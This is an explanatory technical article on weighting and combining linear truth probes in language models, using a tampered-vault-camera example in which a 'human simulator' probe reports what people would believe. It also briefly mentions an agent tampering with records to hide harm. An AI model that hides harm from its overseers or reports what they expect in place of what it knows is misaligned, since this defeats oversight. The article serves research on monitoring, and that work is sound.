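Since the scores are linear, a weighted sum of probes is also a linear probe, whose direction is the weighted sum of theirs. Both rules therefore choose one direction from all those that the candidates can form together. This limits the random ensembles, because a layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations and the best combination of 128 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.18 with any given target direction. Using 256 directions raises this to 0.25. If a truth feature is salient, principal components are more likely than random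 directions to capture it.

Bayesian model averaging combines probabilities instead of raw scores, which can change the answer. Suppose probe B gives a score of −2 and probe H gives +6. Their average score is +2, which the squeezing step turns into a probability of 0.88. If each score is first turned into a probability, the results are 0.12 and almost 1, which average to 0.56. The two methods differ because probabilities stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far one very confident probe can move the average.

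### Where the ensembles helped

Canavan and colleagues tested these ensembles, along with single probes and prompting methods, on questions where another feature competed with the right answer. In the maths tests, the model had to pick the correct solution from two, and one of them, chosen at random, had the distracting feature.

| Question | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which maths solution is correct? | A professor's stated answer | Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy |
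| Which maths solution is correct? | Extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Which maths solution is correct? | Past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Is this political statement factually correct? | Political leaning | All methods followed political leaning more, except ensembles of principal components |
| Is this news comment sexually explicit? | Toxicity | All methods followed toxicity about as much or more, except one that used prompting |

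Of these, the professor's answer most closely resembles the human simulator's problem, and it did the most damage. Weighting many probes gave its best result on the political statements, where a single principal component followed political leaning but the ensembles of components did not. The same kind of ensemble failed on the news comments. It isn't clear why, but political leaning may have lain along only a few leading components, which the others could outweigh, while toxicity may have been spread over more of them.

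The consensus ensembles also benefited from labels that developers wouldn't have in practice. A method without labels can separate true statements from false ones without showing which group is which, so for such methods Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose the orientation with the higher AUROC.

A single probe sometimes beat all the ensembles. One test involved distinguishing safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained only on the number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87, and no other method exceeded 0.75. With the 8B model, the same type of probe reached only 0.67.

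The last test mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, which have no correct answer. A good method should give the value judgments scores near the middle. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in the mixed scores came from within the maths questions:

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G and P are the scores on maths and politics, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. The result is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and close to 100% if the political scores cluster around the maths average. No method without correct labels for these questions reached 60%. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in their summary of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that some label-free methods had learned to tell maths from politics. Others treated value judgments like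 ordinary facts, and one prompting method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

The probes in an ensemble might disagree about a question that has no answer, but a weighted sum or average of their outputs hides the disagreement.

### Gentle weights and steep ones

If two probes have AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.80 on the easy task, the softmax weights them at e^(0.05/0.1), or about 1.65 to 1. The likelihood rule favors the better probe far more strongly. With 100 labels, it gave odds of 59,049 to 1 between the layer-12 and layer-20 probes, whose accuracies also differed by 0.05. AUROC and accuracy are different measures, but if the two gaps were equivalent, the likelihood rule would give a ratio near 1.65 to 1 only with four or five labels.

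The softmax formula doesn't use the number of labels, so even with 10,000 easy labels, when a gap of 0.05 can hardly be luck, the weights are still 1.65 to 1. These weights make little sense as a response to sampling error. They make more sense if the main doubt is whether success on the easy task carries over to the hard one, because more easy labels do little to settle that. A probe that is slightly worse at comparing numbers may well be better at detecting tampered footage, and the softmax keeps it in the average.

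The drawback is that the average also includes poor probes. The next table shows how much weight one informative probe gets in an ensemble of 128 if all the others perform at chance on the easy task.

| AUROC of the informative probe | Weight relative to a guessing probe | Share of all the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 148 | 54% |
| 0.85 | 33 | 21% |
| 0.80 | 20 | 14% |
| 0.00 | 0.007 | 0.005% |

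Even a perfect probe gets barely more than half the weight. This does little harm if the scores of the probes with chance accuracy are unrelated, because they mostly cancel out. But probes with chance accuracy on number comparisons may all respond to political leaning in the hard set, and their scores would then add up.

A probe in the last row ranks every easy question backwards, so reversing its sign would make it perfect on those questions. Such cases are likely because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Unless developers orient the components first, the formula discards some of the most informative ones.

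A probe's influence also depends on how much its scores vary, because the ensemble adds up raw scores. If one probe's scores vary ten times as much as another's, it has ten times the influence at the same weight. Canavan and colleagues tried to remove this difference by giving all the probes' scores the same variance, but performance got worse on the test with the professor's answer. A plausible explanation is that the adjustment amplified many minor directions that carried mostly noise. Without the adjustment, the ensemble has a built-in preference for salient features, much like a prior that favours small weights.

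If B and H do equally well on the easy task, as Jayabahu's conflicting probes did on ally trials, the softmax weights them equally, just as equal priors would.

### Whether the candidates differ enough

Averaging removes errors that differ from probe to probe, but it can't remove errors that the probes share. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, give a formula that helps to show how much this matters. Let d be the gap between a probe's average score on true statements and its average on false ones, measured in units of the scores' spread within each group. If the scores follow bell curves, then

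AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. Averaging K equally good probes multiplies d² by K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two probes' scores within each group. A probe with d = 1 has an AUROC of 0.76 on its own. Averaging gives:

| Correlation ρ | 2 probes | 128 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

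With a correlation of 0.5, 128 probes do no better than two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, averaging achieves almost nothing.

Probes from different layers seem to vary in useful ways. Guo and colleagues trained one probe on each layer of six models and averaged the raw scores with equal weights. The average predicted truthfulness better than the single layer that did best in training. They also tried Fisher weights, which account for how well each probe separates true from false and how the probes' scores correlate, but AUROC differed by at most 0.72 percentage points. With less training data, the Fisher weights did worse unless the researchers stabilized the estimated correlations. So when probes for the same property are trained on different layers, including all of them matters more than weighting them well, and a Bayesian average that collapsed onto one probe would waste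 information. But the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so these results don't show what happens when only a few probes are right about a new kind of question.

Changing the type of classifier may add less variety. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared three linear probes and a small neural network on eight Llama models. In the more capable models, the four performed almost equally well. They may still have made different mistakes, but their similar performance gives little reason to expect much from averaging them.

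Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured shared mistakes directly, using pairs of probes on two different models. If the probes accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two probes each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.28, this rises to 8.5%.

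That correlation is the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for a simple type of probe, whose direction is the difference between the average activations for true and for false claims. They tested 15 models on five datasets. Using these probes instead of the models' written verdicts reduced shared mistakes from 13.3% of false claims to 9.1%, but almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts. Pairing models from different developers' families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, which output a probability, the same pairing raised shared mistakes from 8.4% to 8.9%.

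These figures apply to supervised probes judging fixed claims. Two probes on the same model also share its activations and misconceptions, which might make their errors more correlated, but the study didn't measure this. Some of the correlation comes from training on the same examples. It fell by 0.043 when the two logistic probes learned from separate halves of the labels, so developers can make candidates slightly more independent by varying their training examples.

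Gorbett and colleagues also suggest finding some shared mistakes without labels by testing probes on a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two probes classify both claims as true, both probes must be wrong about one of them. The check misses consistent mistakes, where the probes classify the false claim as true and the true one as false. On three of the four datasets with suitable pairs, 23% to 73% of the shared mistakes of probes trained on both claims were consistent. A human simulator's mistakes would also be consistent, so this check would miss them, as contrast-consistent search does.

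When two of the simpler probes gave the same result for a claim, the best way to check whether both were wrong was to use the more accurate logistic probes on the same models, which had an AUROC of 0.90. Adding a more accurate probe can therefore help more than adding another similar one.

### Truth directions that change with the task and the layer

An ensemble also fails if no member or combination of members gives the right direction for the new task. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and maths. The probes transferred well between some of the general knowledge datasets, but mostly poorly elsewhere.

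They then took the probes from six of the tasks and used labels from the seventh to find the best weighted sum. It still did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task. This is stronger evidence against averaging than the failures Canavan and colleagues reported, because the weights were fitted to the seventh task itself. Softmax weighting also produces a weighted sum of probes, but it sets the weights with much less information.

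The title somewhat overstates how different the probes' directions are. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, but two random directions in the main model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so probes with a cosine of 0.4 are clearly related. Cosines also explained only 35% of the variation in how well probes transferred.

Results can differ even more sharply between layers than between tasks. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama 3.1 8B, probes from layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on the first kind but had an AUROC near 0 on the second, which means they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers onward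 got both kinds right.

If developers set the weights using only plain statements, a probe from layer 7 and one from layer 25 would get nearly equal softmax weights, but on a negated statement they would push the weighted average in opposite directions. This is easy to fix, because anyone can label a few negated statements. Guo and colleagues didn't face this problem when they averaged all the layers, because they trained and tested each probe on the same kind of statements.

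Probes can also do poorly on harder tasks in later layers. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at layer 25 on statements about counts over two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France"). Its AUROC was only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Even adding an instruction to judge whether the statement is correct changed the probe directions, especially in the early and middle layers. The weight a probe gets on number comparisons is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on a different task with a different prompt.

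There is some evidence that stronger models are more consistent. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six in the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B. Success meant only an AUROC above 0.5, a low bar. The mixed result for the 8B model may also reflect the choice of layer. Bao and colleagues probed it at layer 12 or 13, and Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 12 the general truth direction is about as strong as the direction that reverses under negation.

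### The nearest Bayesian methods

Two other methods apply Bayesian statistics to probes but don't test an average of rival truth probes. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) fitted Bayesian regressions that predict each layer's activations from the previous layer's, with separate sets for questions the model answered correctly and incorrectly. They then measured which set fitted a new question better. They weighted these measurements using an ordinary sparse regression trained on correctness labels, so the weights weren't posterior weights. The Bayesian step added little. On Qwen3-8B, the best version and a sparse regression on the raw activations both had an AUROC of 0.829.

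Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, came closer to true Bayesian averaging. Their method starts with a prior distribution over all linear probes, updates it with the labels, and averages the predictions of the probes that remain plausible. It also distinguishes uncertainty caused by a fuzzy concept from uncertainty caused by too few examples. But they tested it on concepts in images, such as object shapes and colours. A Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the best probe's weights, could similarly average truth probes, but there seems to be no published test of that on rival truth probes either.

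In the earlier layer with two activations, B reads x₁ (+1 or −1) and H reads x₂ (+2 or −2), and x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign on labelled questions. In a small calculation of how such a method might weight only B and H, B got about 0.07% of the weight under the Gaussian prior of width 0.5.

Suppose the prior now covers every pair of weights (w₁, w₂), and the labels establish that w₁ + 2w₂ = 2.2, which gives a true statement a probability of 0.9. On the tampered footage, x₁ is −1 and x₂ is +2, so the score is −w₁ + 2w₂, with a mean of 1.32 and a standard deviation of 0.89 given the labels. Probes that classify the diamond as gone keep about 7% of the posterior weight, a hundred times B's share on the two-probe list, and the average probability that the diamond is still there is about 0.76 instead of 0.90.

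The average doesn't collapse, because the prior now includes all the mixtures of B and H. It still leans towards H, but only because x₂ is twice as large as x₁. If both activations were the same size, the average would be 0.50.

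## What do other ways of combining the probes report?

Bayesian model averaging assumes that a single probe produced all the labels. Stacking and Bayesian model combination drop this assumption and fit mixtures of probes that predict well. A worst-case report gives the lowest probability of safety among the plausible probes, and an interval report gives the lowest and the highest. The choice of method matters a lot in the vault question. When a thief has tampered with the camera, the belief probe B gives a probability of 0.1 that the diamond is still there, while the human simulator H and the surface-feature probe S both give 0.9.

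### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights whose mixture best predicts held-out labels. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, recommend choosing the weights w₁ to w_K that maximise

(1/n) × Σᵢ log( Σ_k w_k × p_k(yᵢ) )

Here p_k(yᵢ) is the probability that probe k assigns to label i when trained without it. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Bayesian averaging multiplies each probe's probabilities over all the labels before comparing the probes. Stacking mixes the probes' probabilities separately for each label, so a probe can get weight for being right where the others are wrong, even if its total score is lower. Reichelt and colleagues explain that a stacking weight estimates the probability that a new label comes from a given probe, not the probability that all the labels did.

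Stacking and Bayesian model averaging differ greatly for the probes on layers 12 and 20, which got 85 and 80 labels right out of 100. If the two probes disagree on 15 labels, the posterior odds favor the layer-12 probe by 59,049 to 1, but stacking gives the probes weights of 0.71 and 0.29. When they disagree on a question, the stacked mixture gives the layer-12 probe's answer a probability of 0.67, which matches the share of disputed labels that probe got right (10 out of 15). More labels in the same proportions don't change these weights. Stacking puts all the weight on the layer-12 probe only if that probe is right in at least 90% of the disagreements, the rate its stated confidence implies.

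But with only 15 disputes, the weight of 0.71 has a standard error of about 0.15. Yao and colleagues also found stacking unstable in very small samples. In their simplest simulation, the data came from a bell curve centred on 3.4, and the eight candidates were bell curves centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Bayesian averaging converged on the curve at 3, while stacking kept a mixture of curves and predicted better at all but the smallest sample sizes.

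In the vault example, B and H got 19 of the 20 labels right and S got 16. If S also misclassified the blurred frame that B and H got wrong, stacking gives it a weight of exactly zero, because it was never right where they were wrong. If S had instead classified that frame correctly and missed four robberies, its score would still be 16 and its posterior weight still 0.0007, but stacking would give it a weight of 0.125.

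Stacking doesn't determine how to divide the remaining weight between B and H. For each label, B and H give the same probability, so every division has the same score, and the probability of safety can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. A program will still return a single number, which depends on details such as its starting weights. A typical procedure that starts with equal weights and treats B and H alike returns 0.50.

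Yao and colleagues say this lack of a unique answer is harmless when the tied candidates are copies of each other. They added more and more copies of the curve centred on 4 to their list. This increased the curve's total prior weight, which made Bayesian averaging worse, but left the stacked prediction essentially unchanged. B and H give the same answers only on the labelled questions, so the choice of weights affects the prediction for the tampered camera.

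Copies of a probe can still skew the combined probability. If the developers collect ten versions of H and one of B, with equal priors, Bayesian averaging gives a probability of safety of 0.83. Stacking from equal starting weights gives the same number, because all eleven probes score equally well. Yao and colleagues mention one remedy, a dilution prior, which gives less weight to candidates that resemble others on the list. The developers would have to measure resemblance on many kinds of unlabelled questions, because on the labelled ones B resembles H as closely as the versions of H resemble each other.

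Yao also describes hierarchical stacking, in which the weights vary with the input. In principle, B could then get more weight on tampered footage and less elsewhere. But without labels from tampered footage, the method has to estimate those weights from other footage, where B and H tie.

### Clarke's four scenarios

Whether stacking or Bayesian averaging works better depends largely on how the true model relates to the candidates. Clarke (2003) tested this in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking* with three regression models. The first uses variables 1 to 3, the second 4 to 6, and the third 7 to 9. Clarke generated samples of 100 from four true models and measured the average squared error in the estimated coefficients.

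| Variables in the true model | Bayesian averaging | Stacking | Picking the most probable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1, 2, 3 (on the list) | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| B: 1, 2, 4, 7 (parts of all three) | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| C: 1, 2, 4, 10 (parts of two, plus a new variable) | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| D: 1, 2, 10, 11 (part of one, plus two new variables) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Bayesian averaging did best when the true model was among the candidates, and stacking did best when the truth combined parts of several candidates. In scenario D, neither method could represent the two new variables, which acted more like noise, and Bayesian averaging did slightly better.

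Small errors in the list could be enough to reverse the ranking. In another test, the true model was the sum of three variables, and the list included it. Bayesian averaging had an error of 0.043, and the best of four versions of stacking had an error of 0.045. When Clarke changed the exponents of two of the variables from 1 to 0.8 and 1.2, the error rose to 6.25 for Bayesian averaging and 4.53 for the best version of stacking. But that version had been by far the worst in the first case, with an error of 0.412. The other three versions had errors between 6.03 and 6.25 after the change, so most of stacking's advantage came from a version that performs badly when the list is right.

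When the list contained every combination of four variables, Bayesian averaging and the best version of stacking were within 0.03 of each other. Clarke suggests starting with stacking on a list of widely spaced candidates, building a finer list around those that predict well, and then switching to Bayesian averaging.

That advice would suit probes on different layers, which make different errors on labelled questions. In all of Clarke's scenarios the data help distinguish the candidates, so the results don't help in choosing weights for B and H.

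### A prior on mixtures

Minka, who described Bayesian averaging as soft selection, suggested applying the same formulas to combinations of candidates. Monteith and colleagues developed this into Bayesian model combination. If e is a mixture with a particular set of weights, then

P(true | x, D) = Σ_e P(e | D) × p_e(x)

where p_e(x) is the mixture's output and P(e | D) is its posterior weight. With enough labels this average also collapses, but onto the best mixture instead of the best single candidate.

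Monteith and colleagues tested the method on their 50 data sets with ten decision trees each. They gave each tree a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and gave every combination the same prior probability. Mean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 81.6% for Bayesian averaging. The new method was more accurate on 33 data sets and less accurate on 12. About a quarter of the total difference came from the yeast data, on which Bayesian averaging had done so badly. A version that concentrated its search around promising weights reached 84.0%. Boosting, an older method that trains each new tree to focus on earlier trees' mistakes, reached 83.6%, and neither version was significantly better than that.

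In the first version, no tree could get more than 3/12 (25%) of the weight, so the average could not collapse onto one tree. Some of the improvement may have come from this limit rather than from the Bayesian weighting. On a task designed so that one component was exactly right, Bayesian averaging had an error of 0.006, compared with 0.071 for bagging, which gives each component an equal vote.

For the vault, suppose that every mixture of B, H and S is equally probable at first. After the 20 labels, the average probability of safety is 0.57, and 90% of the posterior probability lies between 0.23 and 0.87. The average is above 0.50 because S's three extra errors reduce its average weight only from 0.33 to 0.18. More labels of the same kind would eventually eliminate S and bring the average to 0.50. But the 90% range would widen slightly, to between 0.14 and 0.86, because those labels contain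 no information about how to divide the weight between B and H.

A simplicity prior has a weaker effect on mixtures than on Bayesian averaging. If the developers halve a mixture's prior for each extra bit in the average length of its members, and H is 10 bits shorter than B and S, the result is about 0.79, compared with 0.90 for Bayesian averaging. This is one of many possible priors on mixtures, and the developers can't tell from the labels whether it is the right one.

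### The most cautious plausible probe

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give an argument for not averaging at all. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One unknown member is right. An equal vote fails if that member is in the minority, but the highest probability of harm that any member gives can't be lower than the right member's. For probes, the corresponding report is

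lowest p_k(x) among the plausible candidates

where p_k(x) is the probability that the diamond is safe. For the tampered camera, this is 0.1.

The drawback is that one bad probe can determine the result. Suppose a fourth probe, N, gives the same answers as H by day but always outputs 0.1 at night. If all the labelled footage comes from daytime, N fits as well as B and H, and the guards get a warning every night. A few labels from quiet nights would expose N, but long lists of probes have many such faults. If each of 50 probes independently raises a false alarm on 2% of safe questions, at least one does so on about 64% of them (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

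To limit this problem, the developers need a rule for deciding which candidates are plausible. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose one for an idealized agent that plans for the worst case. The agent selects models of the world in order of posterior weight, highest first, until their total weight exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the best outcome under the least favourable of these models. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experimental study in which planning for the worst case without such a limit did more harm than good.

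With β = 0.95 and equal priors, the rule keeps B and H, drops S, and reports 0.1. If N is also on the list, two correct labels from quiet nights are enough to drop it.

### How a cautious rule loses B

Suppose again that H is 10 bits simpler. Its posterior weight is then about 0.99902, which exceeds 0.95, so H is the only plausible probe and the worst case is 0.9. Even β = 0.999 is too low to keep B. If H were 65 bits simpler, β would have to be within about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ of 1 to keep B. So once nearly all the weight is on one probe, the worst case is that probe's output.

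Cohen and Hutter face the same difficulty in their main safety theorem, which concerns events that have never happened before. For each such event, they consider a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, no observation can separate this model from the true one, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value, just as it does for B and H. As long as the alarming model stays in the plausible set, the agent won't cause the event by its own action. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

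1 − (1 − β) / (prior weight of the alarming model)

If that prior weight is 0.001, the theorem guarantees a probability of at least 90% at β = 0.9999 but gives no guarantee at β = 0.999. It also assumes that the true model is on the agent's list.

Bengio and colleagues multiply each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm it predicts, then report the probability of harm from the theory with the largest product. With equal priors, the product is about 0.45 for B and 0.05 for H, so this rule reports B's probability. But it switches to H's when H's weight is more than 9 times B's, a gap of only 3.2 bits.

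Bengio and colleagues prove that, for independent data and with enough observations, the reported probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's. This result requires the true theory to have some prior weight and all the theories to make different predictions about the data. B and H make the same predictions about the labelled questions, so the result doesn't apply to them. Bengio and colleagues leave obtaining reliable data about harm to future work. They point out that an agent might also be able to tamper with the record to hide harm, as the thief does with the camera.

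### Defining plausibility by fit

Developers can avoid losing B to the prior by leaving the prior out of the definition. For example, they could keep every probe that gives the held-out labels at least 1/100 of the probability that the best probe gives them. B and H both pass, no matter how much simpler one is than the other, but S fails because it gives the labels only 1/729 of the best probe's probability.

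This filter is still sensitive to wrong labels. Each convincing fake that a person marks as real divides B's relative probability by 9, so three of them would exclude B. The filter would also exclude the layer-20 probe, although that probe's five-answer deficit may be due to chance.

A sign test is less strict. Developers could drop a probe only if it loses so many of its disagreements with the best probe that two equally good probes would split them this unevenly less than 5% of the time. The layer-20 probe would pass this test. B would also pass after three mislabelled fakes, since equally good probes would split three disagreements this unevenly a quarter of the time. Six such fakes would exclude B if no disagreements went in its favour. With few labels, however, the test would also keep bad probes such as S, which loses all three of its disagreements with B and H.

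An interval report needs an equally careful definition of plausibility. If H is 10 bits simpler, a posterior-weight threshold of 0.95 would reduce the interval to a single value of 0.9, and the guards would not see that the probes disagree.

### What the guards can do with each report

Suppose that missing a theft costs eight times as much as raising a false alarm. To minimise the expected cost, the guards should raise the alarm whenever the probability of safety is below 8/9, or about 0.89. All the methods in the next table would lead to an alarm when the priors are equal. When H is 10 bits simpler, some of them don't:

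| Report | Equal priors | H simpler by 10 bits | Alarm when H is simpler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging | 0.50 | 0.90 | No |
| Stacking from equal starting weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Bayesian model combination | 0.57 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Worst case, β = 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| Rule of Bengio and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| Worst case among probes that fit | 0.10 | 0.10 | Yes |
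| Interval among probes that fit | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.90 | Yes, if the guards act on the lower end |

As H's prior advantage grows, two of the cautious rules stop warning the guards before the plain average does. The rule of Bengio and colleagues stops at odds of 9 to 1, and the worst case with β = 0.95 stops at 19 to 1. The average stays below 0.89, and so keeps warning the guards, until about 71 to 1, because even a small weight on B matters when a missed theft is so expensive. At these costs, a worst-case rule needs a β of at least about 0.986 to be as cautious as the average.

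If a missed theft is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, the guards should raise the alarm even on ordinary footage, because no probe gives a probability of safety above 0.9. Changing the combining rule wouldn't help, so the developers would need probes that can justify more confident answers.

The interval also distinguishes two situations that the worst case doesn't. When a robber is plainly visible, B and H both output 0.1, and the guards can call the police. When the camera shows a convincing fake, the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and the sensible response is to open the vault and look. If the guards can't open the vault, they need a further rule, such as acting on the lower end of the interval. If B is missing from the list, the interval and the worst case both give 0.9 for the tampered camera, so the guards get no warning.

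Cohen and Hutter's agent can similarly hand a decision to a trusted mentor. It does so more often when the mentor seems likely to achieve much more than the worst-case plan would. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that it asks for help less often over time. Opening the vault also gives the guards a trusted label on a question that separates B from H.
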